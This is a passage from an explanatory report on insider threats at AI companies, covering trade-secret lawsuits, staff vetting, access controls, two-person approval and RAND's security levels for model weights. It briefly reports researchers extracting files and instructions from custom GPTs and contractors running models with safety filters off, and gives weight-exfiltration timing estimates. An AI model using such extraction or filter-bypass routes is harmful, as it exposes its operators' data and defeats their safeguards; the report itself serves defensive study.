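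More than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI, and the 14 whose devices OpenAI agreed to copy are about 3.5% of them. That share doesn't measure how many took something, because Apple can only point to people it has noticed. But Apple's own lawyer told the judge that OpenAI had "a few bad apples" rather than 400.

### OpenAI's case against Apple

Hours before the October hearing, OpenAI made a similar accusation against Apple. It said an unnamed employee had joined from Apple and returned there after about six months. On 2 June 2026, his last day at OpenAI, he allegedly sent over 100 confidential files to personal accounts. Infobae's *OpenAI acusa a Apple de obtener información secreta* (2026) reports that the files allegedly included images of an unreleased device, engineering specifications and supplier details. OpenAI says he later presented its plans to senior Apple managers,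 including a vice-president responsible for operations in Asia.

OpenAI turned this into a countersuit on 27 November. Arab News' *OpenAI countersues Apple in row over trade secrets, suppliers* reports that OpenAI now referred to "dozens" of documents about a prototype and said he gave the July presentation "at Apple's request". The lower number may reflect a narrower set of files. The alleged request matters more, because OpenAI is accusing Apple itself of seeking the information. If OpenAI had alleged only that a new Apple employee possessed its files, its case would have had the same weakness as xAI's case against OpenAI.

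Apple says it has found no evidence for the accusation, has policies against using former employers' secrets, and would help remove any OpenAI information found on its systems. Both companies have asked for a jury trial. No court has decided whether either stole from the other.

### Non-compete agreements and the fear of being sued

In many places, an employer can ask staff to sign a non-compete agreement, a promise not to work for a competitor for a period after leaving. California, where most leading US AI companies are based, doesn't enforce these agreements. Section 16600 of its Business and Professions Code voids any contract that stops someone from practising a lawful profession, trade or business, with narrow exceptions, such as for someone selling their own company. Since 2024, California has also barred employers from trying to enforce non-competes signed in other states.

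Trade secret law is more important to Californian companies because they can't use a non-compete to stop an engineer from joining a rival. They have to show that the engineer took or misused something. A non-compete would be a poor way to prevent that anyway, since it would keep honest engineers out of work for a year without stopping a dishonest one from selling the files.

OpenAI argues that companies use trade secret suits to get around the ban. It told Judge Lin that xAI was losing staff and had sued to intimidate employees who might want to leave. Part of xAI's complaint supports this argument. It named five people who, according to OpenAI, had only worked with confidential information at xAI and then joined OpenAI. OpenAI's lawyers answered that "mere access is not misuse". If access were enough, almost any senior researcher who changed jobs would be a suspect.

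A lawsuit can also harm an engineer long before a verdict. Within a week of being sued, Li had to surrender his devices and stop working in his field for competitors. An innocent engineer facing the same demands would still need a lawyer, and a new employer might decide it was easier to hire someone else.

Still, a company whose files have gone to a rival has few remedies besides suing. Confidentiality agreements offer little protection if nobody enforces them. The suit against Li alleges specific acts on specific dates. Courts can also reject weak claims, as Judge Lin did with the one against OpenAI, although that took about nine months. Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler Quoted in Ars Technica Article About xAI v. OpenAI Lawsuit* quotes the trade secret lawyer's summary of the ruling: "hiring from a competitor is not the same as stealing trade secrets from one."

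It is hard to know how much these suits deter people from moving. Apple has sued two of the more than 400 employees who went to OpenAI, or about one in 200. If being sued cost an engineer $2 million in legal fees and lost pay (an invented figure), the expected cost of moving would be about $10,000. An engineer who took nothing should face a lower expected cost, and many would accept it for a large pay rise. But people may worry more about a small chance of ruin than this calculation suggests, and a well-publicised suit reminds everyone who stayed of that risk.

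A company may have good evidence against one engineer and also want its suit to make his colleagues nervous. The most useful test is probably whether the suit identifies particular files or disclosures, or is mainly about who left and where they went.

OpenAI's countersuit challenges a narrower restriction, a clause that bars former Apple employees from recruiting their old colleagues for a year. Employees can still take jobs elsewhere under such a clause, but a whole team is less likely to follow its manager and take its shared knowledge along.

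### Leftover access and mixed accounts

An employer's carelessness can leave a former employee with access they should have lost. Apple says Liu got into its network storage through a bug, while OpenAI blames the way Apple managed its accounts. In either case, an engineer at a competitor could still open Apple's files. Apple could have prevented this by checking, after he left, that none of his old logins or devices still worked, which an employer can do without suspecting the employee of anything.

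Staff can also leave with work files in their personal accounts. CNN's *OpenAI countersues Apple in ongoing trade secrets fight* reports OpenAI's claim that Apple encourages staff to keep work files on their personal iCloud and iMessage accounts, then makes those who join competitors leave on the day they give notice. OpenAI says these "trapdoors" give departing staff no time to separate work files from personal ones and allow Apple to accuse them of theft later.

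Apple replies that it trains staff to keep work and personal files apart, gives them a separate iCloud account for work, and doesn't pursue people who keep files by accident. OpenAI's argument also wouldn't explain downloads that someone made after leaving. But people do keep files by accident. If an engineer photographs a prototype for a work message, her phone may copy the picture to her personal account, and she may still have it years after returning every company device.

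### Pasting secrets into chatbots

Employees can also give information away by using a convenient tool. In the best-known early example, Samsung employees reportedly shared sensitive data with ChatGPT at least three times in 2023. According to Quartz, one pasted in source code from a faulty semiconductor database for help with it, another entered confidential code to find a fix for broken equipment, and a third submitted a whole meeting to get minutes. They were trying to work faster, not to hurt Samsung, so training that only warns about spies would probably not have stopped them.

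Once someone has sent text to an outside service, their employer can ask for its deletion but can't be sure who has seen it. A company can reduce the temptation to use unapproved services by giving staff an approved chatbot, with a contract that limits what the provider keeps and uses. If a company bans chatbots without offering an alternative, staff may just paste the text into them on personal phones.

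Uploading files to a custom chatbot can expose them to other users too. Quartz reports that Jiahao Yu of Northwestern University and other researchers tested more than 200 custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that people set up with their own instructions and documents. The researchers got the chatbots to leak their files in every case and their instructions in 97% of cases. These early results may not apply to current systems, but a contractor who gives a public chatbot an internal manual so that it can answer questions may still be publishing the manual.

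Engineers sometimes publish code that contains an API key, a long password that lets a program use a service. Anyone who finds the key can use whatever it unlocks, which at an AI company might include an unreleased model. The company has to cancel the key and check what it was used for. Deleting the code isn't enough, because someone may already have copied the key, and the earlier version often remains in the project's history. Staff can also expose documents by setting them to "anyone with the link" so that outside contractors can open them, then forgetting to change the setting when the project ends.

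### Everyday precautions

OpenAI's rules about logos, screen filters and whiteboards address mistakes that people can make without using a computer. Mint reports that the company often reminds staff of these rules, including on Slack.

Wiping whiteboards is probably the most valuable of these habits at an AI company, because a visitor can photograph the description of a whole training method in a second. It also takes almost no effort. Screen filters make it harder for someone in the next seat to read a screen, but they don't help when an employee reads a confidential plan aloud on a call.

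## How do companies decide whom to trust with secrets?

A company can hide a training method from visitors, but the researchers who use the method have to know it. The company therefore has to decide whom to trust, first when it hires people and ideally again as their jobs and circumstances change. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community for roles that watch for internal risks, and that it told the Financial Times it vets staff strictly. AI companies reveal little about what such vetting involves, and *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study from the think tank RAND, found only limited details.

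### What a company can check

Most checks compare an applicant's claims with a record that someone else keeps. This table is a simplified version of the limits on a private employer in California.

| Subject | What a check can show | Main legal limit |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Whether the applicant is the person named in the documents | The company may not demand extra documents because of someone's citizenship or national origin |
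| Work history and degrees | Whether the applicant held the jobs and earned the degrees they list | If an outside firm investigates, the applicant must agree in writing and can ask for its report |
| Criminal record | Convictions for theft, fraud or computer crime | The company may not ask before making a conditional offer, and must then consider how the offence relates to the job |
| Debts | Money trouble that someone offering a bribe could exploit | California bans most credit checks by employers, with an exception for jobs that give access to trade secrets |
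| Outside jobs, investments and other conflicts of interest | A second employer, a start-up or a stake in a supplier | Few limits on asking, but the company mostly depends on an honest answer |
| Family and contacts abroad | Ties that a foreign government could exploit | The company may not question only people of one national origin |

Federal law bars employers from asking about an applicant's health before offering the job. It also bars most private companies from giving applicants lie-detector tests, which US intelligence agencies use on their own recruits.

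Checks at hiring are most useful against false identities, because the applicant is already lying by then. Constantin quotes a filing with the US financial regulator in which Anthropic said it had been a target of "individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue. North Korean IT workers are the best-known example of such applicants.

California gives job applicants the right to see an outside firm's report on them, which complicates counterintelligence checks. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) cites Senate testimony by Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organisation that works against economic espionage. He said the rule can stop companies from checking for foreign influence at all, because a candidate should not see a counterintelligence assessment. A spy could learn from such an assessment, but an honest candidate whom the investigator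 has confused with someone else needs to see the report to correct it.

### Personality tests

*Fixing Insider Threats in the AI Supply Chain*, a 2023 forum post, recommends in its summary that AI companies screen applicants for "dark personality traits" such as deceitfulness and emotional coldness. It mentions correlations between these traits and deliberate harm by insiders but gives no figures. Later, the post calls such screening impractical because applicants can hide the traits. This objection is more convincing than the recommendation, since deceitful applicants are the most likely to lie on a personality questionnaire.

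Psychologists have found that some integrity tests modestly predict everyday misconduct at work, such as petty theft. The tests may not predict espionage, which is so rare that researchers would have to test an enormous number of employees to find out.

Because theft is rare, even a very good test would mostly flag innocent people. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 would ever steal a secret, and a test flags 90% of those people and 10% of everyone else. Among 10,000 applicants, it would flag nine future thieves and 999 people who would never steal anything. A company that rejected everyone flagged would lose about a tenth of its candidates and still hire careless people who leak secrets by mistake.

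### Checking again after hiring

A check at hiring can't detect a problem that develops later. Aviv Nahum, whose company sells software for detecting insider risk, told the Wall Street Journal that the traditional approach is to verify someone's identity and then trust what they do, Mint reports. He has a commercial interest in criticizing this approach, but the known cases support him. Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019, the year before he began exchanging messages with a recruiter about work in China and about three years before his first upload. Ahmad Abouammo joined Twitter in 2013 and met his Saudi contact in 2014. Nothing public suggests that either man's record would have given his employer a reason to reject him.

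Abdulrahman Alfozan may be another example. A Saudi royal who kept in touch with him tried to hire him for an AI start-up, according to *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* in The Indian Express. If this began after OpenAI hired him in July 2025, no check at hiring could have found it. His lawyer has called the allegations against him "wholly out of character".

A company could ask staff every year to declare outside jobs, investments, gifts and long trips abroad, and could repeat its records checks when someone moves to a more sensitive role. A declaration in late 2022 would have required Ding to disclose, or lie about, the offer to become Rongshu's chief technology officer and a stay of almost five months in China. The company could have acted on a lie without first finding a stolen file, even though the lie wouldn't have proved theft.

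Repeated checks miss things too. Abouammo's Saudi contact sent money to a Lebanese account in the name of Abouammo's father, which an American credit check would not have shown.

*Malicious Insider Threat to Strategic Enterprises*, by the security firm SentinelOne, suggests that AI companies go much further and copy the controls on the US government's most secret programmes, including checking each person's reliability and monitoring their travel. It concedes that this ideal may be unreachable. The forum post warns that extreme monitoring damages trust, and recommends a gentler review in which colleagues check in with each other about money, stress and health, and a report about someone usually leads to help. The gentler approach may also produce better information, because people admit more when they expect help.

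### Matching the vetting to the access

Examining everyone as closely as the person who can copy the model weights would be expensive and intrusive. Just Security proposes three tiers:

- Most staff would need only a check of their immigration status and a search for their names on government lists of restricted people.
- People who use unreleased models, or who test whether a model can help with weapons or cyberattacks, would also answer questions about their foreign contacts. US arms-export rules already use a similar test, which covers regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, and business ties there.
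- The few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would complete a detailed questionnaire and undergo continuous vetting.

Tiered vetting suits model weights better than training methods, because much of the research staff has to know the methods. A company would have to put most of its researchers in the upper tiers or accept that people who have had only a light check know some of its most valuable secrets.

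### What a security clearance adds

A security clearance is a government's decision that someone is eligible to see classified information. In the United States, a person can't simply apply for one. An agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor them. Strengthen America's *Security Clearance Modernization*, an unsigned reform proposal, describes the main steps:

1. The applicant fills in a 127-page form covering ten years of personal history.
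2. Investigators search FBI, police and credit records.
3. They interview the applicant and people who know them, and confirm jobs and degrees.
4. An official weighs the results against 13 criteria, which include foreign influence and money problems.

People who receive a security clearance then enter continuous vetting, in which the government checks criminal, financial and terrorism databases for new problems. Even with a clearance, people should see only the secrets their work requires.

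The main advantage of a government background check over a company's own is that it can draw on information only the government has. A private investigator might discover that an applicant once worked abroad, but would not know that a foreign intelligence officer had mentioned the applicant in an intercepted message. Lying on the government's form is also a federal crime, while the only consequence of lying to an employer is usually losing the job.

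Clearances still fail, often because, like checks at hiring, they can miss risks that arise later. Benjamin Bishop, the army contractor who passed classified information to a woman he had met at a conference, was already trusted with military secrets when the relationship began.

### Should the state vet AI company staff?

Mitch and colleagues describe three ways in which the US government could help AI companies vet people in sensitive roles.

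| Option | What the government would do | Who could take part | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full clearance | Investigate people, clear them and keep monitoring them | US citizens only | It would exclude many leading researchers |
| Tailored investigation | Look for specific problems, such as links to foreign intelligence agencies, and leave the decision to the company | Possibly foreign nationals too | The government would need new legal authority |
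| Name screening | Compare names with security databases and report a pass or fail | Anyone whom the company submits | Old or incomplete records could fail innocent people |

In one precedent for name screening, the government checked workers at chemical plants against a terrorism watchlist and found at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism. But a watchlist contains people the government already suspects, so it wouldn't include an engineer who might accept a rival's offer next year.

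The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, gave defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies to protect advanced AI. These partnerships may include help with vetting personnel, but the memorandum doesn't specify which staff the government would vet or how.

Just Security and the RAND team both favour government help. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo includes personnel security in a proposed national programme to raise protection to the top of RAND's five-level scale, which ranks companies by how capable an attacker they can withstand. These endorsements are not entirely independent, because Nevo also advised the RAND team. Anthropic has asked for faster clearances for people in the AI industry so that companies and the government can exchange secret information about threats.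 A company could support this without wanting the state to vet its researchers.

Delay is the most practical objection. The agency that investigates people for clearances already has a large backlog, according to Mitch and colleagues. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) similarly argues that clearances take too long to bring outside experts into government during a crisis. If a company hired 300 researchers a year and each waited four months for approval, it would lose 100 researcher-years of work on its most sensitive projects annually. It could give them other work in the meantime, but some would take jobs elsewhere.

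Requiring clearances would also make companies lose talented foreign nationals, who can't get clearances. The tailored investigation avoids this problem, which makes it the most promising of the three options for AI companies. Companies would still have to collect a lot of private information, though, and might miss people who are careless or short of money.

State influence over research is harder to guard against. An official who can keep a researcher away from the best models can affect what that researcher studies, and a critic of the government might reasonably worry about being denied access because of the criticism. NSPM-11 also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. That provision isn't directly about vetting, but it shows that a company could depend on the same government for contracts and for decisions about its staff.

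Just Security suggests that the government could keep sensitive information to itself and give companies only a recommendation. This would solve Lyons's problem, but it would leave a rejected researcher with nothing to dispute. A reasonable minimum would be to let the researcher appeal to someone outside the investigating agency who could see the evidence, even if the researcher could not.

### Foreign researchers and the fear of Chinese spies

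These proposals matter to AI companies because many of their researchers come from abroad. Just Security cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were born or educated in another country. This group includes naturalised citizens and Americans who studied overseas, as well as foreign nationals.

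Antena 3's *„China deja are spioni” în laboratoarele de AI ale SUA* cites figures from the think tank MacroPolo that put researchers from China at 38% of the top AI specialists working in the United States and Americans at 37%. These figures cover elite researchers across the country, so they don't give the proportion of Chinese staff at any particular company.

Mint reports that several Trump administration officials see AI companies' employment of Chinese nationals as a security weakness and allege that some of these employees share secrets with Beijing. Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, said on a podcast that there was a 90% chance that Chinese spies were already inside the companies. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, called the claim irresponsible. Coxon's experience was in training models, not counterintelligence, and Antena 3 reports no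 evidence for his figure.

Even if Coxon is right, his estimate is only weak evidence about any individual. Suppose a company employs 1,000 Chinese nationals, each equally and independently likely to be a spy. The chance of at least one spy would reach 90% if each person had only about a 0.23% chance of being one. On average, two or three of the 1,000 would be spies and more than 990 would be innocent.

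In January 2026, eleven US senators called for a complete ban on Chinese citizens at the Energy Department's national laboratories. According to The Tribune's *US senators urge ban on Chinese citizens at national labs*, about 3,200 Chinese nationals received permission to work there in the 2024 fiscal year. The senators argued that Chinese law obliges citizens to help the country's intelligence services, that Beijing intimidates people overseas, and that the department can't properly vet so many applicants.

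The argument about intimidation is the strongest because it applies even to completely loyal employees. But it depends on whether Beijing can reach a person's relatives, and citizenship is a poor guide to that. A naturalised American with parents in Shanghai may be easier to pressure than a Chinese citizen whose whole family lives in California. A ban would also push researchers towards China, which Just Security calls the main alternative destination for AI talent.

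### Discrimination law and export rules

US companies generally can't refuse to hire someone for being Chinese. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination by national origin, and the Immigration and Nationality Act bans some discrimination by citizenship. Both have exceptions for certain legal or national security requirements, but a manager's general worry about espionage doesn't qualify.

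Export rules can still require a company to treat some foreign staff differently. If an engineer in San Francisco shows controlled technology or source code to a Chinese colleague at the next desk, US law may treat this as an export to China. Lawyers call this a "deemed export", and the company may need a licence for it. The table shows how the two sets of rules apply to three invented researchers, all born in China.

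| Researcher | Can the company reject her because of her citizenship? | Do deemed-export rules apply to her? |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen | No | No |
| Permanent resident | Generally no | No |
| Chinese citizen on a temporary work visa | The citizenship provision doesn't protect her, but singling out Chinese applicants may still be national-origin discrimination | Yes |

Ding had been a permanent resident since 2021, so these rules would not have kept Google's documents from him when he began copying them in 2022.

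The company has to apply for a separate licence for each Chinese national whose work does require controlled technology, and keep that person away from the work while it waits. Under the separate rules for military technology, the government's policy is to refuse such licences for Chinese nationals. Just Security therefore expects companies to exclude them from some work, such as tests designed to make a model produce weapons information, without banning them from the model entirely. An AI company may also have to log staff prompts and its models' outputs, because an unreleased model could generate controlled information that isn't in any stored file.

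The government can extend these controls quickly. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person, even inside the United States, access to its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic couldn't screen its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees' access to them. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after negotiations. Just Security also cites a report in The Information that officials had earlier considered barring foreign staff at US AI companies from frontier models, until the industry objected.

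### The China Initiative

The Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from November 2018 to February 2022, is the main recent test of an enforcement programme focused on one country. It had some clear successes. In 2021 a jury convicted Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, of plotting to steal aircraft-engine secrets from American companies, including GE Aviation.

Prosecutors did much worse in their cases against academics, many of which concerned undisclosed Chinese jobs or funding rather than stolen secrets. A jury convicted the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber of lying about his links to a Chinese university and a recruitment programme. But a judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineering professor at the University of Tennessee, after his trial ended without a verdict, and prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

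Critics concluded that investigators had started with people's Chinese connections and then looked for an offence, which frightened scientists who had done nothing wrong. Supporters thought the espionage was real despite the failed cases, and that ending the programme sent the wrong signal to Beijing. When the department closed the programme, Matthew Olsen, who led the national security division, said he had found no racial bias in its decisions. He accepted that grouping the cases under China's name had created a harmful impression of the department.

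The case against Xu is a more useful model for companies than the cases against academics. It began with a specific approach to an employee, a GE Aviation engineer who was invited to give a talk in China. GE Aviation and the engineer then helped the FBI lure Xu to Belgium, where police arrested him.

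## How do companies limit what one person can take or change?

Vetting can't identify everyone who will later steal or tamper with something, so companies also limit what any one trusted person can do. Each usual control blocks a particular kind of act, and most slow researchers down.

| Control | What it stops an insider from doing | What it costs research |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege: each person gets only the access that their current work requires | Opening files and systems that have nothing to do with the job | Waiting for permission, and fewer chance discoveries in other teams' work |
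| Compartmentalisation: few people know all of a secret project | Taking a whole method at once | Repeated mistakes and less advice from colleagues |
| Two-person approval: a second authorised person must consent | Copying weights or changing sensitive code alone | Reviewers' time and delays |
| Hardware that runs weights without revealing them | Reading the weights from a machine that uses them | Less freedom to inspect and alter the model |
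| Limits on outgoing data | Copying very large files quickly | Slow transfers of large, legitimate results |
| Room sweeps and visitor rules | Hiding a recorder or bringing in someone to look around | Little for sweeps, more for bans on phones |

### Least privilege and compartmentalisation

Under least privilege, employees get only the access their jobs require, so an engineer who works on billing can't open the training code, and a researcher loses access to a project when she leaves it. The rule mainly reduces the number of people who could copy sensitive files. It would not have stopped Linwei Ding from copying Google's, because his job entitled him to read them. RAND's report on protecting model weights (2024) also recommends that permissions expire unless someone renews them, so that staff don't accumulate access from old projects.

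Limits on access work only if software enforces them properly. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling firms, which annotate material for AI training, exploited a flaw to get an API key. They used it to run Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview, one of the most capable, outside their assigned work. They took no weights or customer data. The route had been open for several weeks when Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip in April 2026, much as Google did with Ding. Anthropic then contained the problem within 90 minutes.

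Compartmentalisation matters most for training methods. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) call it the central principle for protecting them, because methods can leak through conversations and visible screens as well as files. The specialists they consulted thought it feasible for attackers of any skill level to exploit people and careless procedures.

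Separating research teams prevents useful conversations. Suppose ten teams can all discuss their work, which gives 45 possible pairs of teams. If the company splits them into two groups of five that can't talk to each other, only 20 pairs remain. An insider can then hear about only half of the work, but the company has lost more than half of the exchanges that might have produced a new idea or prevented a failed experiment. Someone also has to combine the two groups' work, and that person still knows most of it.

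Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that basic protection for methods costs little, and that a company could probably adopt a middle level, with formal secrecy labels and separate networks, and still operate as an ordinary company. Their two highest levels include shielded rooms and limits on researchers' travel and communication. A company can choose a high level for its weights and a lower one for its methods. That seems a likely choice, because restricting methods limits what colleagues can say to each other, while restricting weights mostly changes the tools they use.

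### Two-person approval

An engineer may have a good reason to copy a model to a new data centre, so the company can't just forbid it. It can require her to explain the reason to a second authorised person, who must approve the copy. Anthropic (2026) has published plans from October 2024 to give staff only temporary access to weights, after they justify the request, get a colleague's approval and respond to a prompt on a hardware security device.

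Sella Nevo illustrates how much a two-person rule could help by imagining a chief executive who is 98% confident in each of 50 people. The chance that at least one of them would leak the weights is about 64%. If a leak needs two willing people, the chance that the group contains at least two is about 26%, or 6% in a group of 20. The true risk should be lower still, because the two would have to find each other, and a thief who asks the wrong colleague for help will probably be reported.

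The calculation assumes that approvers read what they approve, but a busy engineer may trust a friend and approve a change without reading it. Many systems also have an emergency override that lets someone make a change without review, and RAND warns that two-person approval fails if anyone can bypass it like this. For the code that controls access to weights, RAND's stricter security levels add a wait of at least 24 hours. Otherwise, an attacker who had taken over two employees' computers could propose and approve a change while both employees were asleep.

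If a company makes 400 sensitive changes a week and each review takes 20 minutes, the reviews take 133 hours a week, which is more than three engineers' full working time. Many software companies already review code, so the extra time may be less. A mandatory one-day wait is much more disruptive and is only practical for code that rarely changes.

### Using weights without seeing them

Most employees who work with a model need only its answers, so a company can give them an interface that accepts and returns text without giving them access to the file containing the weights. The interface needs careful design, because even a function that returns one weight at a time would let a script read the whole model through repeated calls.

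Confidential computing moves the protection into the hardware. In the form that RAND recommends, it works like this:

1. A sealed part of the chip creates an encryption key, which never leaves it.
2. The company stores the weights in a form that only this key can unlock.
3. The sealed part runs only code that the company has already checked and signed.
4. This code unlocks the weights, runs the model and releases nothing except the answer.

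An administrator who controls the rest of the machine sees only encrypted data. She could still try to get malicious code signed, so the company also needs two people to approve the signing.

The experts RAND interviewed overwhelmingly supported confidential computing as the next step for protecting weights. In 2024, however, the versions for AI chips were immature and didn't protect against physical tampering.

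Limits on access to a model's weights most affect researchers who study how the model works internally. RAND says that popular software for finding faults in models and examining them needs full access to the weights, which the interfaces RAND recommends would not allow. One alternative is a room with no network connection, where researchers can do whatever they like with the weights but can't bring in or take out any storage device. However, they have to go there to work, and a company with hundreds of such researchers would need many rooms.

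### How long does it take to copy a model?

The size of the weights also helps a company protect them. A model with 1.05 trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights), each stored in one byte, takes up 1.05 terabytes, or 8.4 trillion bits. Dividing that by the speed at which data can leave the company's network gives the time a thief would need to send the file out.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy 1.05 terabytes |
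|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 14 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 23 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 10 days |
| 400 kilobytes per hour, an example from RAND | 300 years |

Limits like those in the first three rows can give the company time to notice a theft, though they don't prevent one. If the security team takes two days to look into an alert, a thief copying at 100 megabits per second has already finished, while one held to 10 megabits per second has about a fifth of the file. But limits are little use if nobody is looking. Google took about 19 months to find Ding's uploads, and in that time a thief could copy the whole model at less than 0.2 megabits per second.

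A thief may not need the whole file either. RAND notes that models still perform decently when each weight uses four bits instead of eight, which halves the size. Many large models also consist of parts that handle different inputs, and a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous abilities. A quarter of the weights at four bits each is 131 gigabytes, which takes 29 hours to transfer at 10 megabits per second, compared with ten days for the whole file. RAND therefore advises companies to assume that the useful size is at most a tenth of the file's size.

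RAND also suggests giving each approved researcher a monthly quota of one gigabyte of output from the machines that hold the weights. At that rate, one person would need more than 87 years to copy the model. RAND would allow perhaps 50 such accounts, though, and an attacker who controlled all of them could copy the model in 21 months, or a version a tenth of the size in about two. The quota would be generous for researchers who need text and charts, since nobody can read a gigabyte of text in a month, but it would restrict those who need detailed recordings of the model's internal activity.

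A tight limit on outgoing data is harder to set when a company serves customers. Suppose users together receive a million tokens a second, at about four bytes each. The company has to let out 32 megabits per second, and at that rate someone who disguised the weights as answers could copy the model in three days. Limiting each machine separately is safer. If 1,000 machines each hold a copy of the model and share the traffic equally, each needs to send only four kilobytes per second, and a thief using one of them would need about eight years. RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits, which some thought extremely useful and compatible with normal work and others thought ineffective and very disruptive. Which view is right probably depends on how finely a company can divide its traffic.

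Output limits don't protect a training method that fits on a page. Even with a limit of 400 kilobytes per hour, someone could send out a page of 3,000 characters in 27 seconds.

### Rooms and visitors

To protect conversations, companies have to check rooms as well as networks. RAND suggests searching the premises for unauthorised devices about once a month, and Anthropic's 2024 plans included regular sweeps with detection equipment and extra ones after particular events. With monthly sweeps, a recorder planted on a random day would run for about 15 days on average before the next search. The recorder at OpenAI had allegedly been in place for only two days. An insider who knows the schedule can remove a recorder the day before a sweep, so irregular sweeps should work better.

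Visitor rules include recording who enters and keeping guests on a separate network. These rules stop outsiders from wandering around and make it harder for an insider to bring one in, but they don't stop an employee who has a badge.

Phone bans take more of a researcher's time than sweeps and visitor logs, which take very little. RAND recommends that companies trying to keep out capable foreign states ban phones and laptops near the machines that hold the weights. Few people work beside those machines, so few would mind. Banning phones from every meeting room would do much more to protect training methods, but every researcher would notice it every day.

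### RAND's five security levels

RAND's scale, which runs from SL1 to SL5, combines these controls with many others. The levels correspond to five classes of attacker, ranked by skill and resources. The researchers identified 38 ways to steal weights, asked experts how feasible each would be for each class, and used the answers to assign defences to each level.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | What it asks about insiders |
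|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Basic security training and access by role |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Regular training and logs of access to weights, but insider threats are outside its scope |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | An insider threat programme, background checks for everyone, two-person approval and restricted interfaces |
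| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Closer checks on the reliability of people with direct access, some integrity testing and no way for one or two people to reach the machines without further approval |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Nobody works with the system alone, and people with sensitive access get physical protection and counterintelligence support |

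SL2 doesn't try to stop insiders, though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a company at that level. At SL3, people with access to weights or other sensitive systems undergo extensive screening every six months. RAND would let at most 100 people run their own code on the weights with limited output, at most 50 use an isolated room, and at most 20 make copies. It also wants staff to know how to report a colleague's suspicious behaviour. It cites a US Defense Department finding that in almost 40% of cases where courts convicted employees of taking data, other people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest.

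SL3 is meant to protect against an employee who acts alone. An employee who works for a foreign intelligence service may have the same access, but also has professional help with choosing what to take and avoiding detection, so a company worried about that threat would have to aim for SL4 or SL5. RAND thought in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably require government help.

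The scale is useful for comparing plans, but it is based on judgement. RAND interviewed 32 experts, of whom only two specialised in insider threats. The experts broadly agreed about SL1 and SL2 and disagreed more about each higher level. Some thought SL3 was enough to stop everyone, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Some also said the weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or impractical. Interfaces that let people use a model without being able to copy it could narrow this disagreement, because those users add much less risk.

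### Where do companies stand?

Outsiders have to judge a company's security mostly from what it chooses to disclose. The opinion piece *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading AI companies at roughly SL3, but this is an informed guess with no audit to support it. It notes that Anthropic lets its computers run only approved software, which RAND requires at SL4. Anthropic also limits outgoing bandwidth, but it does this through its network, while SL4 requires the limit to be in the hardware.

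The piece also lists several lapses at Anthropic. In March 2026, a misconfigured publishing system revealed information about Mythos Preview early, and the company later exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code, by mistake. These lapses show that a company can meet a demanding standard in one area and be careless in another, though neither shows that someone could have taken the weights. RAND warns that extra effort on protecting one route doesn't make up for a gap in another.

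### What do developers promise?

Anthropic has said the most in public about insiders. Its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections are for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Under the 2025 version of its policy, the security part of ASL-3 was meant to stop attackers including internal employees, though some employees were excepted.

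Anthropic widened the exception on 14 May 2025. According to Anthropic, the policy had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", and the revision excluded "both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders". The footnote applied "sophisticated" to any insider, regardless of skill, who had continuing access to systems that process model weights or could request temporary access. Anthropic therefore still promised strong protection against a sales employee, but not against the engineers best placed to steal a model.

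Anthropic called the revision minor, but made it about a week before first applying ASL-3 to a model, Claude Opus 4. Loosening a standard just before having to meet it makes it look as though the company fitted the standard to what it had already achieved.

One critic also pointed out that Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Anthropic's models in their own data centres, where their staff could get physical access to the machines. Anthropic had promised protection against corporate espionage teams, and the critic argued that this had to include teams at those three companies. An Anthropic employee replied that people with authorised access at a data-centre partner also count as insiders, because protecting weights from them is difficult in the same way. He added that the main worry at that level of capability was terrorists, whom ordinary security should stop, and that he would push for clearer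 wording.

The reply is a reasonable account of the risk, but it makes the exception much broader. The critic had thought the exception covered 50 to 100 people, and estimated that the broader reading covered 2,000 to 3,000. If Anthropic were 99.9% confident in each person, the chance that none of them would leak the weights would be about 93% for 75 people and 8% for 2,500. Most readers would probably not guess that a footnote about insiders included another company's technicians.

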